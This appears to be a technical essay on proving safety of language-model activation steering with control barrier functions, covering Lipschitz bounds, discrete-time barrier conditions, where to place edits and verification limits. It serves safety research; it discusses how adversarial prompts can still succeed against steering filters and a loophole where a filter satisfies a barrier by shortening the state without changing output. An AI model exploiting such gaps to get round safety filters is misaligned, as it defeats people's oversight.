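The model that matched the standard one also needed four times as many training tokens. Its Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ is probably very loose, as Newhouse and colleagues note, because the activations stayed far below the sizes the calculation allows for. But a bound this loose doesn't help a barrier proof, even if the model behaves well.

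The model with a bound of 10 nearly meets the assumptions of the continuous-time results. If the block's Lipschitz constant is 1, the layer update $(\mathrm{block}_l(x) - x)/N$ has a constant of at most $2/N$. Over $N$ steps these constants add up to at most 2, so the exponential factor in the distance bound is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, compared with the earlier $8\times10^{13}$. However, this model predicts the next token correctly only about half as often.

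On a much smaller task, keeping the Lipschitz bound small did not hurt performance. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and reached a validation loss of 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may be poorly tuned. Their bounds grow rapidly with the number of layers unless every weight norm is held to 1.

The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. It identifies no transformer with certificates as strong as those for convolutional networks, and it describes Lipschitz transformers as better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

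## How large would the margin be at the depth of a real model?

For a stack of 32 layers, the curvature margin can be as small as a few percent of the safe set's radius if we check the barrier condition at the states the layers compute. If a proof covers only the continuous trajectory of the differential equation, we have to bound how far the layers stray from it, and that bound can be hundreds of thousands of times the radius. All the calculations here are illustrative. They use measured inputs from the works named beside them and simple barriers chosen for the arithmetic.

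### Checking the condition at the layer states

In one layer, curvature can lower $h$ by at most $\frac{M}{2}|g|^2$, so this drop depends on how long real updates are. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) gives this length indirectly for GPT-2 XL, an open model with 48 layers. From layer 5 to layer 41, the length of the model's state grows by about 4.5% per layer.

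An update must therefore be at least 4.5% as long as the state, and it has this minimum length if it points the same way as the state. If it is at right angles to the state, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1}$, or about 30%. The actual length seems to be between these two values. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention and feed-forward outputs are too short to explain the growth if they are uncorrelated with the state, but would cause much faster growth if they pointed exactly along it.

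Over 32 consecutive layers from this stretch, the state becomes about 4.1 times longer. Let $R$ be its length at the end, and let $h$ depend only on the last position.

A linear barrier has $M = 0$, so its curvature loss is zero in every layer and over the whole stack. For a quadratic barrier, suppose the state has to stay within a distance $R$ of some fixed reference state $c$:

$$h(x) = 1 - \frac{|x-c|^2}{R^2}.$$

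This $h$ is 1 at the centre of the ball and 0 on its boundary. Since $M = 2/R^2$, the loss in one layer is $|g|^2/R^2$.

| Update length, relative to the state (illustrative) | Largest loss in one layer | Total loss over 32 layers | Extra radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.0019 | 0.021 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.0092 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.084 | 0.94 | 39% |

The last column assumes that the model meets only the original barrier condition, with $\alpha\tau \le 1$, and that the condition also holds in a band outside the ball. If a state starts safe, its barrier value can then fall no lower than minus the total loss, so the state stays within a ball enlarged by the extra radius.

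To keep the state inside the original ball, the updates have to meet the strengthened condition. At the boundary, the continuous-time condition only forbids updates from pointing outward, while the curvature margin requires each update to have an inward component of at least $|g|/(2R)$ times its length. For the longest update in the 10% row, this means pointing about 3 degrees inward from the tangent, and in the 30% row about 8 degrees.

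These requirements are modest, but the safe set is generous, since the ball's radius equals the length of the state. If the ball is a tenth as wide, every loss is 100 times larger. The loss from the 10% updates is then up to 0.92 in a single layer, nearly the full height of the barrier. The longest 30% update is longer than the smaller ball's diameter, so it would move any state in the ball out of it.

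The shape of the barrier can also reduce the required margin. If $h$ curves only along one direction, only the part of the update in that direction adds to the margin. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers per token, so an update in a random direction has on average 1/1,600 of its squared length along any given direction. But a direction that matters for safety is unlikely to be random with respect to the updates, so the reduction would have to be measured.

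### Which updates does the calculation leave out?

Other models take longer steps. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth per layer of 11.1% for GPT-2 small, 7.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 32.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, so their updates must be at least that long relative to the state. *The residual growth landscape* reports that, across 43 open models, the state is 5 to 2,747 times as long at the last layer as at the first. This ratio shows no correlation with the number of parameters, so one model's margin can't simply be reused for another of similar size.

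Updates also vary in size within a model. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measures how far each layer turns the state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most values in the middle layers are below 0.1, but the final layer tends to turn the state much further. Because the loss grows with the square of the update's length, one update ten times as long as the others adds more loss than the other 31 combined.

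It also matters whether we measure updates relative to the state or in absolute terms, because the margin for a ball of fixed radius depends on their absolute length. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that updates in Llama 3.1 70B become much smaller relative to the state around the middle of the network, then grow again in the last few layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute length of the updates rises most steeply in the last third of the network. Late layers can therefore need the largest margin even where their updates are small relative to the state.

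The first position in the text is an extreme outlier. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a 310-fold peak in its norm at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. A quadratic barrier that included this position could have a loss about 96,000 times larger, because the loss grows with the square of the norm. Applying the barrier only to the last position avoids this.

Most importantly, the GPT-2 XL figures describe ordinary text, but a proof for a whole region must account for the longest update anywhere in it. When Heimersheim and Turner applied the attention weights to random normalized vectors, which aren't the worst case either, the combined output was five times as long as the real attention output. If entire updates were five times longer, the total loss in the 10% row would rise from 0.10 to about 2.6.

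### Bounding the distance to the flow

Sander and colleagues bound the distance by $C_N(e^\Lambda - 1)/(2N\Lambda)$, where $C_N$ is the largest acceleration of the continuous trajectory. Here the whole stack spans one unit of time, so $\Lambda$ is 32 times the Lipschitz constant of one layer update. Even a constant of 0.5 per layer gives $\Lambda = 16$.

We can turn the factor into a distance by assuming that all layers are identical and no update is longer than $G$. The field then doesn't change with depth, so $C_N$ is at most $\Lambda N G$ and the bound becomes $\frac{1}{2}G(e^\Lambda - 1)$. For layers that differ, holding each layer's field constant until the next layer gives the same bound. The table uses $G = R/10$, which is close to the longest update in the 10% row above.

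| $\Lambda$ (illustrative) | Constant per layer | Factor before $C_N$, $N = 32$ | Distance bound | Layers needed for a bound of $R/10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.027 | $0.086R$ | 28 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.46 | $7.4R$ | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 34 | $1{,}100R$ | 350,000 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8,700 | $440{,}000R$ | 140 million |

For the layers to be safe, the flow must stay at least this distance inside the ball. No point of the ball is further than $R$ from its boundary, so the bound is useless unless it is below $R$. That requires $\Lambda$ to be below about 3, which means a constant of at most 0.095 per layer.

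Trained layers exceed this. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* gives measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Let $J$ be the matrix of a layer's derivatives and $I$ the identity, so that $J - I$ belongs to the update alone. The ratio

$$r = \frac{\|J - I\|_F}{\|J\|_F}$$

falls from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the network. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

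The ratio $r$ gives a lower bound on the update's Lipschitz constant. The identity has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{d}$, where $d = 4{,}096$, so the triangle inequality gives $\|J\|_F \ge \sqrt{d} - \|J-I\|_F$. Substituting this into the ratio gives $\|J-I\|_F \ge r\sqrt{d}/(1+r)$. The largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector is at least its Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the Lipschitz constant is at least $r/(1+r)$. This bound is 0.49 for the largest ratio and 0.34 for the smallest.

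For Llama 3.1 8B, $\Lambda$ is therefore at least $32 \times 0.49 \approx 15.7$, about the value in the last row of the table. A more careful bound could give each layer its own constant, but if no layer has a ratio below 0.518, those constants still add up to at least 10.9, and the exponential factor is at least 54,000. The measurements come from 1,000 Wikipedia passages with attention restricted to a single token, so a proof that covers more states could need larger constants.

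The distance bound also has to cover every position, because an error at one position can reach the last one through attention. $G$ must therefore include the outlier at the first position, which a direct check of the last position can ignore. Unlike a direct check, the bound also compounds the Lipschitz constants of all the layers.

The value $M = 2/R^2$ doesn't apply to the second-order barrier of Silvestre and colleagues, because that barrier's curvature constant also depends on the layers' derivatives.

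### Would more layers help?

If $\Lambda$ and the largest speed $V = NG$ stay fixed as the number of layers grows, the distance bound is $V(e^\Lambda - 1)/(2N)$. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ then requires

$$N \ge \frac{V(e^\Lambda - 1)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This formula gives the last column of the table, with $V = 3.2R$ and $\varepsilon = R/10$. The total loss in the direct check also falls like $1/N$, because each update has length $V/N$ and the loss per update depends on the square of that length. Doubling the number of layers would halve both values, but only the one from the direct check is small enough for that to help.

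There is some evidence that deeper models take smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the average update shrinks as models get deeper. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of an independently trained deeper one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

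But smaller steps don't have to follow a common flow. *Inverse Depth Scaling* considers it more likely that many similar layers reduce error by averaging, like an ensemble of models, than by discretizing a smooth flow. Under averaging, each update can shrink like $1/N$ while neighbouring updates still differ by as much as their own length, so the bound for a smooth interpolation between layers doesn't shrink. Whichever bound we use, a deeper model has a new field that needs its own safety proof.

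We could instead keep the trained weights and split each layer into $k$ smaller steps, adding $g/k$ each time and recomputing $g$ in between. This brings the computation closer to the flow, but it produces a different model, whose answers may be worse, and the original model remains as far from the flow as before. At $\Lambda = 16$, the worst-case bound would require about 4.4 million small steps per layer.

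*A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* bounds the distance between layers and flow by a constant times the step size, but gives no numerical value for the constant. The bound also holds only while the trajectory stays in a chosen region. To use it in a safety proof, we would first have to show that the trajectory stays there, which is itself a forward invariance problem.

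### How loose is the worst case?

The distance bound can be far larger than the actual error, because $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the field varies without distinguishing growth from decay. For example, the one-dimensional equations $dx/dt = -16x$ and $dx/dt = 16x$ both have $\Lambda = 16$. Suppose each starts at $x = 1$ and is divided into 32 steps. In the first, each layer halves the state, and the layers stay within 0.12 of the flow, although the bound is about 2.2 million. In the second, the flow ends near 8.9 million and the layers near 430,000, so the error is in the millions.

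In a trained transformer, errors can grow in some directions and shrink in others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, between 17% and 30% of the eigenvalues of the average $J$ have magnitude greater than 1.

An error would grow at the full exponential rate only if it lay in the most amplified direction at every layer. Fernando and Guitchounts tested something close to this by comparing the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap was 0.016, the value expected for random directions. For the updates alone, it was 0.019. Errors that one layer amplifies therefore lie mostly outside the directions that the next layer amplifies most, which is a good reason to expect the actual distance to be far below the bound.

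This is truer in some cases than in others. In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap for the updates alone reaches 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the derivatives of all 32 Llama layers together, the result depended mainly on about seven of the 4,096 directions. A random error has only a small component along those seven, but an attacker who can search for prompts may find an error with a large one.

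We could measure the actual distance on a given prompt by solving the differential equation with very small steps and comparing the result with the layer states. A small distance would show that the flow approximates the layers well on that prompt, but we don't need it to check whether the layer states are safe, because we can evaluate $h$ at those states directly.

Many such tests do support a statistical claim. If 1,000 prompts drawn independently from one source produce no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts from that source would produce one. But this bound doesn't apply to prompts from a different source, and someone trying to break the model would choose those.

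## Can safety be proved on the layers themselves, without the differential equation?

Yes, we can prove safety on the layers themselves by comparing $h$ before and after each layer instead of using its rate of change. The comparison works for steps of any size and needs no Lipschitz constant. But it makes choosing a correction harder, and a safe output may not require safety at every layer.

### The discrete-time condition

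Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended barrier functions from continuous to discrete time and applied them to a walking robot. In the form that *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, the condition for a stack of layers is

$$h(x_{l+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_l), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

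If $h(x_l) \ge 0$, then $h(x_{l+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h(x_l) \ge 0$, so the next state is safe. Applying this inequality at every layer gives $h(x_l) \ge (1-\gamma)^l h(x_0)$. The proof doesn't depend on how the state gets from one layer to the next, so the update can be large, $h$ need not have a gradient, and a mixture-of-experts router can switch experts abruptly.

For the rotating disc, an Euler step from the circle lands at $h = -\tau^2$, outside the disc. The discrete condition is therefore violated at every positive step size $\tau$, although the continuous condition holds.

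With $\gamma = 1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. Smaller values keep the state further from the boundary, and $\gamma$ can change from step to step, as in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021).

Each layer $l$ can also have its own barrier $h_l$. The condition then becomes $h_{l+1}(x_{l+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)h_l(x_l)$, and the same proof works. Unlike the continuous-time condition, this one doesn't need the barrier's derivative with respect to depth.

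To prove safety in advance, we have to show that the condition holds for every safe state, which means bounding what a layer does over a whole region. We can instead run a filter with the model, which only has to evaluate $h$ on the state a layer has just produced and correct that state if the condition fails.

### What makes the condition harder to use?

The continuous condition is linear in the control input. In the discrete condition, the input can pass through a layer and then through $h$, and both are nonlinear. Breeden and colleagues note that the discrete condition is therefore not necessarily linear in the input, and Agrawal and Sreenath had to solve a nonlinear program instead of the quadratic program used in the continuous method.

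How bad this is depends on where the input enters. In the first-token method of Silvestre and colleagues, an input needs two layers to reach the last token, so testing one candidate input means running two more layers. It is much easier to add an edit after the layer, as Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, do:

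$$x_{l+1} = \varphi_l(x_l) + u_l, \qquad \varphi_l(x) = x + g_l(x).$$

The model computes $\varphi_l(x_l)$ anyway, so the only nonlinearity in the edit $u_l$ comes from $h$. The allowed edits form a convex set if $h$ is concave, as it is for the disc, but may not otherwise. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2025) calls non-concave barriers a crucial limitation, because finding a safe input then requires non-convex optimization, which can be too slow for real-time use. The problem can be non-convex even if the system is linear, according to *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025). Taylor and colleagues show that a suitable choice of barrier and approximate step can keep the problem convex.

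For edits after a layer, the one-step inequality from earlier gives a simple solution. Let $D = (1-\gamma)h(x_l) - h(\varphi_l(x_l))$ be the shortfall. If $D$ is zero or negative, the state needs no edit. If $D$ is positive and the gradient of $h$ has Lipschitz constant $M$, an edit is sufficient when

$$\nabla h\cdot u - \frac{M}{2}|u|^2 \ge D,$$

with the gradient taken at $\varphi_l(x_l)$. The shortest such edit points along the gradient and, for $M > 0$, has length

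$$\frac{|\nabla h| - \sqrt{|\nabla h|^2 - 2MD}}{M},$$

provided that $2MD \le |\nabla h|^2$. For a linear barrier, the length is just $D/|\nabla h|$.

The curvature margin now depends on the length of the edit rather than that of the whole layer update. For the rotation with $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the layer moves a state on the circle a distance of 1, to a point with $h = -1$, and an edit of length 0.41 brings it back to the circle. With $\tau = 1/32$, the edit has length 0.0005. The edit also works for $\tau > 1$, where no inward pull inside the layer could keep the state in the disc.

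For a neural-network barrier, we may not know $M$. The filter can then propose an edit, evaluate $h$ at the edited state, and try a different edit if the condition still fails. Some correction always exists if edits can be any size, because the filter could replace the state with a stored safe one. But that would erase what the state encoded about the prompt, so the filter needs a small correction. The formula doesn't give one where the gradient of $h$ is small compared with the shortfall.

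The continuous condition is still useful for proposing the edit, because it gives a direction and a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. Tran and colleagues measured 2.4 milliseconds per steered token for the closed-form version of BarrierSteer and 34 milliseconds when a solver handled the barriers separately. SaP, an earlier method that searches for its edit by gradient descent, took 191 milliseconds. An exact check afterwards requires one more evaluation of $h$, and the guarantee then depends on that check.

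### Does every layer have to be safe?

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) explains that the model decodes only the last layer's state into the next token. A state could cross the boundary at layer 10, return at layer 12, and still give a harmless answer. A filter at every layer would edit that state for no benefit. If the aim is a safe final state, it is enough to evaluate $h$ once, at the last layer, and correct the state there if necessary.

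Such a late edit is much like filtering tokens. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the state into scores for the possible next tokens, so changing the state amounts to changing those scores. CBF-LLM changes the resulting probabilities directly.

An edit at one middle layer has a different weakness. BarrierSteer edits the state at layer 20, and in a model with 32 layers, twelve more then act on the edited state. None of them has to respect the barrier. To cover them, let $\Phi$ be the combined effect of the remaining layers and $H$ the barrier on the final state. The exact barrier at the edited layer is then

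$$h(x) = H(\Phi(x)),$$

which is nonnegative exactly when the final state will be safe. But each evaluation means running the rest of the model, and a gradient means differentiating through it. A classifier trained on layer-20 states is a cheap substitute, with no guarantee that it agrees with $H(\Phi(x))$.

Intermediate states affect later tokens. In the equations of *Selective Steering* (2026), attention at each layer uses that layer's states at all positions up to the current one, so an edit at layer 10 stays available to every later token. An edit to the final state affects later tokens only through the token generated. A last-layer filter can still guarantee $H \ge 0$ on every pass, but it may have to repeat the same correction because the states in earlier layers haven't changed. An early edit's persistence can be a drawback, though, if the edit was a mistake.

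### Are early corrections smaller or less damaging?

The main argument for acting early is that later layers may amplify a small edit. Suppose each later layer multiplies the edit's effect on $H$ by a factor $a$. To produce the same change at the end, an edit made 12 layers earlier must be $1/a^{12}$ times as large as one made at the last layer. That is 0.56 times as large if $a = 1.05$, and 1.85 times as large if $a = 0.95$. An early edit can therefore be smaller only if the layers amplify the direction that matters for safety.

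The growth of the state offers some indirect support. *Self-Improving is Often Sudden* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model with 28 layers, the length of the state rises from 47 at the first layer to 371 at the last. If the necessary edit is a fixed fraction of the state, an edit at the first layer is about an eighth as long as one at the last. However, each block normalizes its input, so how much an edit disturbs the computation depends on its size relative to the state, which is the same in both cases.

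Skifstad and colleagues provide the most relevant experiments. At each layer, they average the states for desirable and undesirable prompts and take the difference as a direction, $v_l$. They then set a target $\beta_l^*$ for how far the last token's state should extend along it. To plan the edits, they approximate each layer by its matrix of derivatives at a typical state, and solve for the edits that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared edit lengths. The resulting edit is

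$$u_l = (\beta_l^* - v_l\cdot x_l)\,K_l v_l,$$

where the matrix $K_l$ accounts for how the later layers will carry the edit onward.

They argue that methods which push each layer's state back into a safe set without looking ahead make large edits that harm performance. They cite earlier studies in which editing all layers worked best, and report better control of toxicity and truthfulness than competing steering methods.

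This is evidence for planning ahead, but it doesn't settle whether every layer needs a barrier. A sum of squares favours many small edits. If layers pass edits on unchanged, splitting a change of length $d$ into 32 equal parts reduces the sum from $d^2$ to $d^2/32$, although the total length of the edits is the same. Experiments would have to show whether the damage to the model's answers also falls by a factor of 32. Skifstad and colleagues' controller also balances error against the size of its edits, so the state can miss its target. They bound that error, whereas a barrier requires that the state never be on the unsafe side.

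The two approaches could be combined. The planned edits would make most of the needed change in the early layers, and an exact check at the last layer would correct any remaining shortfall. For a linear barrier, this last correction has a closed form, and the guarantee wouldn't depend on the linear approximation of the layers.

I know of no direct comparison that would tell us how much early edits help.

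*Mean-field Token Steering* (2026) derives a minimum-effort controller for a transformer with continuous depth. It leaves open how best to approximate that controller with edits at a few layers, and how much the approximation would reduce performance.

### Verifying the remaining layers

A verifier computes bounds on everything the network could output for a given set of inputs. In principle, it could show that every state on the safe side at layer 20 leads to a safe final state. Attention makes this hard because softmax makes each token's weight depend on every token's score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact bound for one part of the problem, the smallest weighted average that softmax can produce when each score lies in a known interval. For $K$ tokens, the method compares $K+1$ candidates instead of $2^K$.

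On a small model that tells two handwritten digits apart, this raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same perturbation size, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in the input embeddings of pretrained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) vary by up to 0.002. This is far less than the change from swapping one token for another. They certified that the predicted token would stay ahead of the other tokens in the top 20 for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the full vocabulary for 20 of 50. For GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they certified only which token receives the most attention in an early layer, which took about 2,700 seconds per input.

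Even these results aren't complete proofs, because for the deeper layers Zhang and colleagues estimate the error of a linear approximation from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. Sampling can miss the worst case, though attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials. The researchers also prove a bound on this error, which was at least 75 times the sampled estimate on a small test model.

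A barrier proof would have to cover all states with $h \ge 0$ at the edited layer, a much larger set than a tiny box around one input. For a single edited state, running the remaining layers gives the final state exactly, so a verifier is unnecessary.

### Building a model with continuous depth

Another option is to design the model to satisfy the assumptions of the continuous theory. Lipschitz-constrained training attempts this for ordinary layers. Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, instead replaced the middle two layers of a six-layer transformer with a differential equation, $dx/dt = F(x,u)$, where $u$ is a number the user sets to steer the output. The model has about 30 million parameters.

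Several earlier difficulties do not arise inside this block. The field is the same at every depth, so it does not change between neighbouring layers. It is a feed-forward network without attention, and its updates are kept small by a learned factor, which fell from 0.1 to 0.065 during training.

Jemley trained the block with four Euler steps and compared its trajectory with that of an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step size to keep the estimated error small. The two trajectories differed by 0.068%. This suggests that the block follows its differential equation closely, although a block that hardly moves the state would also produce a small difference. The difference was measured on particular inputs, so it can't replace an error bound.

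The reported steering accuracies of 98% and 88% are only the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word after one prompt, "The movie was". With the control at zero, the model already gave "good" a probability of 91.4%, so the change for "bad", from 3.3% to 88.1%, is more informative. The training comparison is also limited. After 500 steps, the loss was 6.45, against 6.47 for the ordinary model, and both losses are far too high for a useful language model.

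Jemley doesn't add a barrier or prove a safety theorem. A barrier filter would have to choose $u$ from the current state, and because $u$ is a single number, it may not give the filter enough control to meet the barrier condition everywhere.

The numerical solver also takes finite steps, so its states still need either a curvature margin or the exact discrete check. The adaptive solver evaluated the field 14 times for positive sentiment and 20 times for negative. But an engineer can now change the step size after training. Going from four steps to eight would roughly halve the total curvature loss. The practical-safety results of Taylor and colleagues, which require short enough steps, also become relevant. The guarantee still does not cover the two ordinary layers after the block.

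### A safe state and safe text

The options differ in what they can prove about the state:

| Option | What it can prove | What it leaves open about the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction at every layer | $h_l \ge 0$ at each layer | Nothing |
| Exact correction at the last layer | $H \ge 0$ at the end of the pass | Nothing |
| Exact correction at one middle layer | $h \ge 0$ at that layer | The effect of all later layers |
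| Verification of the remaining layers | $H \ge 0$ for every state in a chosen set | States outside that set |
| Continuous-depth block with a margin | $h \ge 0$ at each solver step | The ordinary layers after the block |

The text may still be unsafe, because a learned barrier is a classifier and can be wrong. A filter that makes the smallest possible edit may also make classification errors more likely. It moves the state just to the boundary, where the classifier is least certain, and the edited state need not resemble any state that real text produces. An error rate measured on ordinary states may therefore be too low for edited ones. Requiring $h$ to exceed some positive clearance would help with the uncertainty near the boundary, but not with the edited states being unlike real ones.

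Normalization creates another loophole. Pre-norm models normalize the final state before computing token scores, so the state's length has almost no effect on the output. If $h$ depends on that length, a filter can satisfy the barrier by shortening the state while leaving the text practically unchanged.

The model then samples a token from its probabilities. Suppose a state counts as safe when the chance of a harmful next token is at most 0.1%. If each of 500 tokens independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 39%.

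In experiments, BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 72% to 1.6% on Llama2-7B, a far larger drop than on Gemma-2-9B. Where an attack still worked, the edit may have failed to make $h$ nonnegative, a later layer may have undone the edit, or the classifier may have accepted a state that led to harmful text. The success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but recording $h$ after the edit and a final-state barrier $H$ at the end of each pass would. An exact discrete-time filter on the final state can rule out the first two cases, but the third requires a better barrier.
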